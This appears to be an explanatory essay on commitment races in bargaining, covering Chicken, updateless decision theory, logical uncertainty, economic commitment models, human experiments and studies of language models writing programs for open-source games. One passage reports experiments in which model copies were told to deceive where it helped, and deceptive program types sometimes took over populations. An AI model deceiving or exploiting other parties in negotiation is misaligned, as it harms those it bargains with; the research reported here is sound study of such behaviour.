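Alice can have reason to swerve even if she isn't certain that Bob's choice will mirror hers. Let m be the probability that it does, and suppose that he would otherwise certainly swerve. Daring is then worth −10m to Alice on average, and swerving is worth −0.5, because Bob swerves whether or not he mirrors her. So daring is better for her only if m is below 1/20.

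If a Bob who doesn't mirror Alice dares 4% of the time, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. The two drivers who crashed earlier would both have swerved if each had seen a 2% chance of being mirrored. With these payoffs, similarity is a powerful reply to DiGiovanni, but it is weaker when conflict is less harmful. If a crash lost Alice 2 points instead of 10, and an independent Bob was certain to swerve, she would dare whenever m was below 1/4.

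Whether Alice should take mirroring into account at all depends on her decision theory. Suppose two exact copies each dare with probability x, randomising independently. Each gets −0.5 − 9.5x² on average, so they do best if they never dare. UDT leads them to this answer because the same program determines what both do.

A causal decision theorist, by contrast, would rather dare if she learns that she is going to swerve, because she infers that her copy will swerve too. If she learns that she is going to dare, she would rather swerve. Gibbard describes a similar case, in which a gene makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. People who cautiously refrain learn that they probably lack the gene and could have smoked safely. In Chicken, a causal decision theorist would regret any plan on learning that she had adopted it, except daring with probability 1/19, as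 in the game's third equilibrium.

DiGiovanni doubts that bargainers will be similar enough for this to settle the matter. Two agents with the same decision theory can have different decision procedures, where a decision procedure is the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. They may model the dispute differently, notice different things about each other or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Agents also won't necessarily all converge on the most effective procedure, because how well a procedure works depends on the opponent. Agents that have met different opponents may therefore come to bargain differently.

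DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, with similarity allowing accurate predictions only within a cluster. Given the threshold of 1/20, this suggests that similarity helps most when agents can't tell whether they belong to the same cluster. If Alice thinks one agent in ten reasons as she does, and has no idea whether Bob is one of them, she should swerve. If she can see that he was built differently and reasons differently, m may be close to zero, and her choice again depends on whether she thinks the chance he will dare is below 1/19.

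Some agents may also be able to make their choices less similar to their opponents'. In the discussion under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that an agent has an incentive to do this if it is confident enough that the other side will concede to a high demand. Exact copies would gain nothing by it, because each would know that the other was doing the same. But if Alice and Bob are only similar, each may hope to be the one who makes their choices differ.

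## Predicting the other player as a way of depending on it

Suppose Bob stays away from the server that holds Alice's program, so that she can't take advantage of his having read it. He may still work out what the program does. He knows something about who wrote it, what she wanted and what she believed about him, and if he thinks about this for long enough, he may become sure that the program dares. He would then rather swerve, just as if he had read the code.

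In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, gave a definition that covers both ways of finding out. A decision procedure updates on a fact if any of its decisions depends on that fact. By this definition, Bob updates on Alice's choice, even without observing anything, if a different choice of hers would have led him to a different prediction and so to a different action.

Better reasoning can therefore be a handicap in Chicken. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes a version of UDT that dares if it can prove that the other driver will swerve, and otherwise swerves. Wei Dai asks how a human should play against this program if it has far more computing power and can simulate everything the human might decide. Dai would dare. The program then finds no proof that Dai will swerve, so it swerves. With the payoffs used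 so far, Dai gets 0 and the program gets −1.

### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

What Alice's program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of pi. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably think it as likely to be even as odd. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what long calculations will return, and refines these probabilities as it runs.

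Omega can use the digit instead of a coin in counterfactual mugging. If the trillionth digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $1,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, as it was with the coin. If you then calculate that the digit is even and update on the result, you refuse. To pay, you must be updateless about calculations as well as observations, which *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* calls "logical updatelessness".

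It is less clear what Omega is supposed to predict here than with a coin toss, because an odd digit of pi could not have been even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), which introduced a version with the 10,000th digit, suggests that Omega edits your program. Omega finds the part that works out whether the digit is even, reverses its answer and runs the edited program.

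Dai asked in the comments whether you would still pay if the question were whether 0 is even. He argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if such a fact were false, so Omega's verdict depends on how it happens to do the editing. Nesov thought the editing was only harder in this case, because so much of your other reasoning relies on the fact.

Dai's objection doesn't apply if Omega only considers what you would do when told that the digit is even, since running your program on that input gives a definite answer. Alice can sometimes ask this easier kind of question about Bob, such as what he would do when told that her program dares. She can do this without imagining a mathematics in which her program returns something else.

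*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that a logically updateless agent, which treats digits of pi like coin tosses, seems to need a "logical prior" that never changes. Such an agent would have to keep paying Omega even when the answer had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. In 2019 Dai said that nobody knew how to build logical updatelessness in general, and *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent can fully achieve it.

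### Order in logical time

A chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and leaves it where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in what some decision theorists call logical time. This informal idea extends Kokotajlo's point that the order of moves depends on what each agent has learned, by including what an agent learns by thinking. If Bob predicts Alice's choice and responds to it, he moves after her in logical time, even if he acts a year before she does.

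Predicting the other player thus puts an agent later in logical time, but in Chicken each driver wants to be earlier. Demski describes UDT as an attempt to move first in every game, or at least to have the option. This works well against updateful agents, which respond to whatever policy they find. Two UDT agents each want to fix a policy before the other does, but each also wants to know how the other will react to it. Working that out takes thought, and Demski argues that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. The result is "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

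The two aims conflict, because choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing a single action, but a policy that others will take into account early has to be simple, quick to choose and easy to predict. One version of UDT lets the agent decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. This helps only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to tell how bad they are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed in a short time.

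Demski also doubts that two such agents would start from similar priors. People often have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If Alice and Bob each set aside what they have learned, neither can tell what the other has set aside.

Sometimes neither choice comes first, because each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes stable loops from unstable ones. Two FairBots form a stable loop, since each cooperates because it has proved that the other will. A program that does the opposite of what it predicts forms an unstable loop with its own copy, because both would do the opposite of whatever they predicted, making the prediction false.

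The program that lost to Dai is of this second type. If two copies of it meet, neither can prove that the other will swerve, because if they could, both would dare and the proof would be wrong. So both swerve, which is a good result. But the program also yields to anyone who simply dares, so its owner might prefer to submit a cruder program.

### What an agent gains and loses by learning

Soto describes a trade-off that applies to every fact an agent might learn. Learning the fact helps the agent choose well when the fact matters, but keeping its choices independent of the fact can help it strategically, because others then can't use the fact to influence it.

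The trade-off would disappear if agents knew in advance exactly what they would face. Suppose that outside Omega's game, the only use for the trillionth digit of pi is to answer a question on a television quiz. You could commit to calculating the digit during the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. Or, if knowing the digit could hurt you only in Omega's game, you could commit to paying Omega and use the digit freely everywhere else. Usually, though, agents don't know which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

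Alice's action may still depend on Bob's choice if she learns everything and then decides what to use. Suppose she makes a sealed-off copy of herself, which works out what Bob will do and passes on only what is safe for her to know. If the copy stays silent whenever it finds that Bob dares, she can infer from its silence that he dares. More generally, if what the copy passes on depends on Bob's choice and affects her action, her action depends on his choice too, and he may be able to exploit this.

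If she fixes the rule for what the copy passes on before it looks at Bob, she has to choose that rule using her prior, like any other updateless agent. Soto concludes that the problem recurs at every level. A procedure for deciding which information to use either depends on all the information or ignores some of it from the start.

Soto represents each updateless commitment as a set of facts to ignore. Suppose Alice could learn whether Bob dares, whether the road is icy, and how common crazy drivers are. These three facts give eight possible sets. Ignoring none of the facts makes her completely updateful, and ignoring all three makes her completely updateless. Ignoring Bob's choice and the ice is more updateless than ignoring Bob's choice alone. But if one agent ignores only Bob's choice and another ignores only the ice, neither is more updateless than the other, so agents can't all be placed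 on a single scale.

A real agent has no complete list of facts to choose from, so it can only adopt a program that sorts facts as they come up, without knowing how the program will sort them all. A program that rejects anything containing the word "dare" is predictable but crude. One that runs a copy of Alice's own reasoning would sort facts better, but she can't easily predict which ones it will accept. Studying either program also requires calculations, and their results may affect which one she picks. Soto didn't expect further work on the formalism to help much in deciding which facts to ignore.

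### Ignoring observations but not calculations

One proposal is to be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. Such an agent pays Omega when the mugging depends on a coin, but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated. A commenter who defended the proposal to Soto said that it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so a commitment race shouldn't drive agents to commit in ignorance. Demski is sympathetic, though uncomfortable about treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

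There is some basis for treating coin tosses and digits of pi differently. Many sequences of coin tosses are possible, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't tell you which one had occurred. A digit of pi has only one consistent value, and you are uncertain about it only because your computing power is limited.

Soto first objects that the line between observation and calculation is not sharp. Alice makes an observation if she reads the output of Bob's program on a screen, and a calculation if she runs the program in her head. Under the proposal, she should ignore the output in the first case and respond to it in the second, although she learns the same thing in both. Soto grants for the sake of argument that all advanced agents would draw the line in the same place.

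The second objection is more serious. An agent that always responds to what it calculates will yield to any opponent it can prove will dare, as the program did against Dai. Everyone would be safer if nobody exploited this, but an agent that expects others to respond to their calculations gains by committing to dare. The proposal's defender accepts some losses of this kind and suggests an agent could limit them with separate commitments, for example by building another agent to act for it. But it would have to make those commitments before doing the relevant thinking, which brings back some of the pressure to commit early.

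### Putting off dangerous thoughts

Kokotajlo suggests controlling the order in which an agent thinks about things. The agent could think about most subjects, including the theory of commitment races, but put off thinking in detail about what particular opponents might do until it had adopted a good way of bargaining.

This would let Alice learn much that Bob can't use against her, and it is probably the most practical of these replies. But she has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it very far. Soto notes that even thinking about a game's basic incentives can reveal something about what the other player will do. If Alice studies Chicken in the abstract and concludes that most drivers in Bob's position would dare, she has already made a rough prediction about Bob.

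She also has to adopt this caution early enough. Kokotajlo thinks things may mostly work out if agents are clever enough to adopt it before they stumble on much about each other. Soto agrees that agents might learn which areas of thought are usually safe, and that advanced agents might do this well enough to avoid the problem. But he isn't confident they would, because an agent may face the choice when it has only just begun to think and some of its beliefs are still wild.

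### Whether programs that discover their choices can race

Another reply is that there is no race. If Alice and Bob are fixed programs, what each will do is already settled. As a commenter on Soto's argument put it, they are discovering their decisions as they calculate, and neither decision comes first just because one program finishes sooner.

Soto accepts that there is a fact about what each program will return. But neither program knows it while it is still calculating, so each has to act on its beliefs about how the two choices are connected. If Alice is sure that Bob's choice is independent of hers, she has no reason to race him. If she thinks he is simulating her, even imperfectly, she may conclude that daring would make him swerve. She may also decide not to simulate him, for fear that he would notice and become more aggressive.

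The reply is therefore right about timing, but two programs that were always going to stop thinking early and dare can still meet and crash.

### Whether knowledge can hurt a well-designed agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop a close relative of UDT, objected that updateless agents need not fear information, because they react to what they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Another commenter suggested that an agent could treat any wish to avoid a true fact as a sign of a fault in its policy, and then repair that fault.

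Soto agrees that a correct updateless agent isn't afraid of facts, and says that his talk of "scared" agents was a caricature. He worries that the agent's prior may lead it to choose the wrong facts to depend on.

The guarantee that knowledge never hurts an updateless agent is also harder to extend from observations to calculations. An agent has to calculate to find its best policy, but a logically updateless agent is supposed to judge policies by the beliefs it held before calculating. If it fixes those beliefs after three seconds' thought, it may still follow a terrible policy however much it learns afterwards. If it waits longer, it may work out what Bob will do before it fixes its policy.

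Extra thought may also hurt an agent by making it too hard to predict, as Dai pointed out in the discussion under Demski's post. If Bob can't tell what Alice will do, he can't respond to it, so she loses opportunities to cooperate with him or to get her way.

### Committing before simulating the other side

If predicting the other side makes an agent vulnerable, perhaps it should commit first and predict afterwards. Knight Lee argued in April 2025, in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, that an agent doing this can choose its commitment carefully, because it faces only two deadlines and neither is urgent. It must commit before it simulates the other side closely enough to learn that side's commitment, and before its own deliberations become too long for the other side to simulate.

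They would still have to choose without seeing each other's demands. Lee replies that in most disputes, agents can make more moderate demands than they would by daring. Two agents dividing a pie might each commit to taking 49%, which avoids conflict. If each commits to 51%, Lee proposes a limited punishment. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

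The further punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%, and if it was wrong, the other side would just cut it back to what it could have had anyway. But the punishment also leaves both agents with little when their demands overlap a lot. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, they get nothing. Lee expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, but DiGiovanni and Soto doubt that they will.

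Lee soon became less confident. On 13 April he gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side too accurately. Three days later he reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns what Lee calls a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that has bound itself to a demand so completely that negotiating with it is pointless. His solution assumes that agents commit to not giving in to rocks. But suppose Alice makes an exception for any agent that turned itself into a rock before it could predict that she would make this exception. She then avoids a damaging fight with such rocks without giving anyone a reason to become one, because the exception excludes any agent it influenced. The exception therefore seems to have no downside for her, and others have the same reason to adopt it.

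Rocks then win if they became rocks before working out that rocks win. This exception rewards agents for committing before they have thought it through, so the race may begin again.

The exception is hard to apply if a rock can hide its past. A commenter argued that if shrewd agents often turned themselves into innocent-looking rocks, others would start to suspect all rocks and refuse them. Lee thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but it requires the refusals to influence agents before they become rocks. At first, that seemed impossible to him when the future rock is too simple to simulate the agent refusing it. He then conceded that a complex agent's decision might rest on simpler reasoning that a simple agent could imagine.

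### Which agents would last longer

Even if updateless agents do well by their own priors, they may not survive for long. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin toss that he wins 60% of the time. To maximise his expected wealth, he stakes everything on each toss. After ten tosses he has on average about six times what he started with, but there is only a 0.6% chance that he has anything left. A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising long-run growth, stakes a fifth of his money each time. His wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run, and he never loses it all.

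An agent that commits to daring because others will probably yield is making a bet of the first kind. If each encounter carries a 4% risk of a fatal crash, it has a 13% chance of surviving fifty encounters. An updateful agent that can see what the other has committed to always avoids the crash, but others may exploit it until it has lost most of its resources. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger, whether in AI training, among agents on Earth or between distant civilisations.

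The comparison is partly about attitudes to risk rather than updating. An updateless agent can adopt the Kelly criterion if that is the best policy given its prior and goals. If a crash would end all its future opportunities, it should include that loss in the payoff for crashing, and it will then dare less often. Selection might therefore eliminate agents with overconfident priors without eliminating updatelessness.

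Selection would not necessarily eliminate drivers who always dare, either. Suppose the other drivers are adaptable, so that they swerve both when they meet a driver who always dares and when they meet each other. With the earlier payoffs, drivers who always dare do better than adaptable ones while they make up less than 1/19 of the population, and worse above that share. If drivers with higher payoffs become more common, the share who always dare settles at 1/19.

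## Bargaining models and experiments in which both sides commit

The drivers in Chicken have only two options, and their commitments never fail. In most bargaining, each side also chooses how much to demand, and someone who has tried to commit may later find that they can still back down. Economists have built models with these features, and in some of them the bargainers fail to agree even though they make no mistakes about each other.

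### When backing down may cost too much

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's account into a formal model:

1. Both sides state their demands at the same moment. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal.
2. If not, each side privately learns how much it would cost to back down. Until then, both know only how likely each cost is.
3. Each side decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, there is an impasse.

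Crawford found that when backing down is unlikely to carry a high cost, every equilibrium involves some possibility of disagreement, according to the summary in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011). One might instead expect an impasse to be a danger mainly when backing down is likely to be costly.

A simplified example shows why. Alice and Bob are dividing $100. Each has a 20% chance of being unable to back down, and otherwise can do so without penalty. The example assumes that anyone who can back down does, and that if both do, they split the money evenly.

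Suppose both plan to demand $50, and Alice considers demanding all $100 instead. There is a 4% chance that neither can back down, in which case she gets nothing, and a 16% chance that only she is stuck, in which case she gets $100. In the remaining 80% of cases she backs down and gets $50. She would get $56 on average, so she raises her demand. Bob reasons the same way. When both demand everything, they reach an impasse 4% of the time and average $48 each, less than the $50 each would get if both demanded half.

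If the chance of being stuck were 80% instead, demanding everything would earn Alice only $26 on average when Bob asked for half, so she would ask for half too. In this example, the even split is stable only if each side's chance of being stuck is at least 50%. When commitments are weaker, people are tempted to demand too much because they probably won't be stuck with their demands.

### Commitments that cost something and may fail

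In Crawford's model, strong commitments can support a compromise. Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), and again in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), by adding a small cost of committing and the option to wait.

Both sides simultaneously decide whether to try to commit to some share or stay flexible. Each attempt succeeds with a known probability q. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, they reach an impasse. If only one succeeds, the other side gives way.

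Suppose the pie is again $100, an attempt costs $1, and two flexible bargainers split the money evenly. Alice then gains nothing by committing to $50 or less. If Bob is flexible, she would get half anyway. If he has committed to less than half, she can take the rest by waiting, and if he has committed to more, her own commitment only causes an impasse. So anyone who commits demands more than half. Any two such demands are incompatible, so moderating a demand no longer reduces the risk of an impasse, and each side may as well demand everything.

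That leaves each of them with two serious options. The table shows their average payoffs in dollars when attempts succeed 80% of the time. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob attempts | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice attempts** | 17, 17 | 89, 10 |
| **Alice waits** | 10, 89 | 50, 50 |

Alice does better by attempting to commit whatever Bob does, and the same goes for Bob. Even if Bob attempts, his attempt may fail, and Alice wants to be committed if it does. Both therefore attempt, and with probability q², or 64%, they end in an impasse. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken.

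If attempts to commit always succeed, the game looks like Chicken again. If Bob attempts, Alice loses $1 by also attempting and gets $0 by waiting, so she would rather wait. There are two equilibria in which one side takes everything, and a third in which each side attempts with 98% probability. In the third, they reach an impasse 96% of the time and average $1 each.

DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents can end up in conflict because their priors are incompatible. These results show that compatible beliefs don't always prevent conflict either. In the 80% case, Alice and Bob have no false beliefs, and each knows exactly what the other will do and how likely an impasse is.

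However, conditional commitments could prevent this particular conflict. Alice and Bob could each submit a program that waits if and only if the other's program waits, as players could in any Prisoner's Dilemma. They would have to do so before either attempted to commit to a demand. This remedy also assumes that two flexible bargainers will split the money evenly. If they would instead argue over the split, they would have to settle that too.

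The timing of commitments also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, incompatible attempts to commit may be unavoidable if the parties can make them only before negotiations start and success is uncertain. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, and a negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible offers and hold out until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the eventual deal. The resulting delay is much less serious than a crash if the parties are able to wait.

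When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule can affect whether the outcome is efficient. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who announce, before each round of voting, that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some minimum. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if it needs only a majority. This is probably because a majority can leave out a player who insists on too much.

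### Choosing when to move

Some models let each player choose between committing early and waiting to see what the other does. Whether moving first helps depends on how the other side responds.

Both players want to go first in Chicken, and also when they make demands on a fixed sum. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that Güth and colleagues added an option to wait to a demand game of this kind in 2004 and found two pure-strategy equilibria, each giving one player almost everything.

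In other games, both players want to go second. In the custody dispute that Kalai and colleagues describe, a parent who could see the other's sealed number before choosing would always win, so neither has any reason to hurry.

Sometimes one player should commit and the other should wait. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens studied this in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1999), in which two firms with different costs can each fix their output early or wait. Van Damme and Hurkens concluded that only the low-cost firm would commit, because committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs. Something similar happens in Chicken if Bob would lose 100 points in a crash and Alice would lose only 10. Alice does better by daring if she is about 95% sure that Bob will swerve, but Bob would have to be more than 99.5% sure that Alice will swerve. If both know this, they have a reason to expect that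 Alice will be the one to commit.

Such differences could help prevent a race by showing which side should give way. They help less when the two sides are evenly matched, or when each misjudges how much the other has to lose. They also give each side a reason to pretend it has less to lose than it does.

### People who can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment in the laboratory with 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder had €12 to divide, and everyone met a new partner each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

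The researchers compared three versions of the game, with 96 students in each. In the first, an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer suggested a division without knowing the smallest share the responder would accept. In the second, the responder first committed to a minimum share, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the third, both players committed at the same time, their commitments became public, and the proposer then made an offer.

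If everyone cared only about money, a responder able to commit should insist on €10, leaving the proposer with €2, the same as they would get without a deal. In the third version, the proposer should never commit. They can wait to see what the responder has committed to and offer exactly that, so committing can only hurt them.

The students behaved quite differently. No responder committed to €10, and most commitments were close to an even split. In the third version, proposers also committed to about half. By the last rounds, almost every commitment on either side was €5 or €6, and nearly all pairs reached a deal. The probability of agreement in this version rose by about two percentage points a round, so the students partly learned to make compatible demands.

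Being able to commit helped responders. By the final round they earned roughly €6 in both commitment games, compared with about €3.60 in the ultimatum game. Proposers earned about as much in the commitment games as in the ultimatum game, so much of the responders' gain came from fewer failed deals.

Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't explain why responders committed to nearly equal shares while proposers in the ultimatum game, who had much the same incentives, asked for considerably more. Two other explanations fit better, namely that people reward others for leaving them good options and that they care about having equal opportunities.

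This is encouraging evidence that two sides can commit without clashing, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone knew the size of the pie, an even split was an obvious compromise, and a clash cost a few euros. The students also had 16 chances to learn what others in the same room tended to demand. Agents in a high-stakes commitment race may have only one chance and may have reason to avoid learning about each other first.

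It is less clear whether people adjust their demands to the risk of a clash. Responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's study committed to about €0.34 less when proposers could commit too. But Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum share and a cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to firmer commitments, but responders made similar commitments whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment.

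People can also commit by sending someone else to bargain. In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, either side gained by using a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could play this role. If a commitment is credible only when no human can intervene, people have more reason to hand decisions over to AI, and a commitment race could start if several of them do so.

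### Language models that read each other's programs

Agents can use conditional commitments only if they can understand one another's programs, which used to be very difficult. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that could read their opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

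Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had also scrambled every other name.

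Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The models could inspect the opponent's program and the results before writing a new program of their own, for ten generations in all. Some copies had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

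The models wrote conditional programs, but most of these did not read the other side's commitment. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first generation and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. The models still responded to the opponent's previous program when they wrote a new one. Another model, acting as a judge, found no such response in only 9.9% of the later programs.

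An agent making a single irrevocable commitment would have no earlier moves or programs to respond to, so it would have to rely on reading the other side's code. These programs largely stopped relying on that method once they had an alternative.

The results also depended on the game. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost two points when the other took their coins. In this game, the models told only to maximise their score displaced both other types.

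*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use commitments that someone else has designed. Six models played four social dilemmas, and all of them consistently defected in the unmodified one-off games. The researchers then added ways of sustaining cooperation. The two that worked best among capable models were a contract that attached payments between the players to particular actions, and a mediator that acted for any player who delegated to it and could take account of who else had delegated. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, and cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated pressure to maximise individual payoffs.

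So models that defect when they can only choose an action often cooperate when they can make conditional commitments. This supports the view, which DiGiovanni accepts, that conditional commitments solve collective action problems. It is much weaker evidence about bargaining problems such as Chicken.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on bargaining problems. They play Chicken, with ordinary and raised stakes, and a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. The models choose actions and demands directly rather than submitting programs that can respond to each other. Models from different companies and generations differ in how they cooperate, which could make their demands harder to reconcile.

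### Conditional strategies that clash

Glass's experiment uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. The first player has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all, and this decision can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model reads both texts and works out what the first player's strategy requires. Nine strategies played one another and themselves in both roles.

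Conditional strategies did best. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, at 40.4. Two other language models repeated the judging, and each matched the original on at least 96% of the decisions.

An aggressive strategy is much more likely to succeed when resisting it leads to a large loss. In Glass's game, a player who refuses to share with a taker keeps all 60 units, so punishing the taker is profitable. In Chicken, refusing to yield to someone who dares means crashing, so the results of Glass's game don't imply that a driver who dares unconditionally would do badly.

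Even in Glass's game, conditional strategies left some things unsettled. Two copies of Mirror face the same circularity as two players who each commit to matching the other, and they share because the model acting as judge resolves it that way. The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone always takes.

Two of the three highest-scoring strategies also came into conflict over how to treat people who share with everybody. The Cooperation coalition takes from these people because their generosity rewards exploiters, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit them. Both strategies are willing to cooperate, but they take from each other when they meet. Glass simulated how their popularity would change under strong selection, starting from 2,000 random populations. In about 80% of cases, the population settled into a state where the coalition thrived and Chivalry almost disappeared.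 In the rest, the reverse happened.

Julian Stastny and colleagues found a related problem among learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They trained agents on bargaining problems with several reasonable ways to cooperate, and agents that had learned different norms of fairness often failed to cooperate with each other. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated much more often. But others can exploit this flexibility, just as they can exploit a program that lowers its demand to avoid conflict.

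## Committing to fair demands and refusing unfair ones

If Alice always lowers her demand to avoid conflict, others will ask her for more, but if she never lowers it, she gets nothing from anyone who disagrees with her. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed demanding a fair share and accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making it. If all capable agents bargained like this and expected each other to, nobody would gain by rushing to commit to an unfair demand.

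### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pie worth 100, and Alice thinks 50 each is fair. Bob demands 60. Alice can accept the remaining 40, or refuse and leave them both with nothing.

If Alice accepts whatever is left, Bob does best to demand almost everything. If she refuses anything below 50, he has no reason to demand more than half, but if he does, she gets nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, when Bob demands 60 of the 100, Alice accepts the remaining 40 with a probability just under 5/6. At exactly 5/6, Bob would average 50, the same as if he had demanded half. If she accepts 82% of the time, she averages 32.8 and he averages 49.2, slightly less than he would get from a fair demand.

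In general, if Bob demands an amount d above 50, she accepts with a probability just under 50/d. His average payoff is then just under 50 however large d is, and neither of them gets anything when she refuses.

| Bob's demand | Alice accepts just under | Alice's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
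| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 44.4 |

Alice should stay a little further below these limits for larger demands, so that Bob does worse the more he asks for.

Other rules also discourage unfair demands but lead to more rejected offers. For example, Alice could accept with a probability equal to the share she is offered. Bob would then earn 24 on average by demanding 60 and 25 by demanding 50, so he would still do best to ask for half. But Alice would refuse half of all fair offers. Mikhail Samin, who defended Yudkowsky's policy in 2024, points out that someone following it accepts unfair offers as often as possible without rewarding them.

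Samin also applies the policy to Chicken. Suppose Alice regards mutual swerving as fair. She swerves if Bob swerves, but if he dares, she dares in reply 6% of the time and they crash. With the payoffs used so far, daring therefore earns Bob −0.6 on average, compared with −0.5 for swerving. If he dares anyway, Alice averages −1.54.

Alice's reply depends on what Bob demands, not on when he committed to it, so Yudkowsky concludes that Bob can't avoid the policy by committing first. Her occasional refusals only need to ensure that Bob doesn't gain by misjudging what is fair. They aren't revenge, since his mistake may be an honest one.

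To do this, she has to know how much Bob would lose in a conflict. If he lost only 2 points in a crash instead of 10, daring would give him −0.12 on average, and she would have to dare in reply more than a quarter of the time to deter him. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, but this could be disastrous against an opponent who has already committed.

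### Two ideas of a fair share

An even split is an obvious choice when two people divide money, but less obvious when the payoffs measure how much each side values an outcome, because those values have no common unit. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), and assumes that each agent has some way of identifying a fair outcome. But two reasonable agents may use different methods.

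Suppose Alice's payoff is x and Bob's is y, both between 0 and 1. If Alice gets x, the most Bob can get is 1 − x². If they fail to agree, both get 0.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here is x(1 − x²). The slope of this product, 1 − 3x², is zero when x is 1/√3, so Alice gets about 0.577 and Bob gets about 0.667.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here each could get at most 1, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving x = 1 − x² gives each about 0.618.

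Alice does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and Bob does better under Nash. If she insists on 0.618, Bob can get at most 0.618, but he insists on 0.667. If neither gives way, they both get 0.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both treat the two sides alike, and each has a principle in its favour, so neither side is being greedy in any obvious sense. The Nash solution stays the same when options the parties wouldn't have chosen are removed. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, a side never does worse because its own options have improved. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two rules to illustrate how cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

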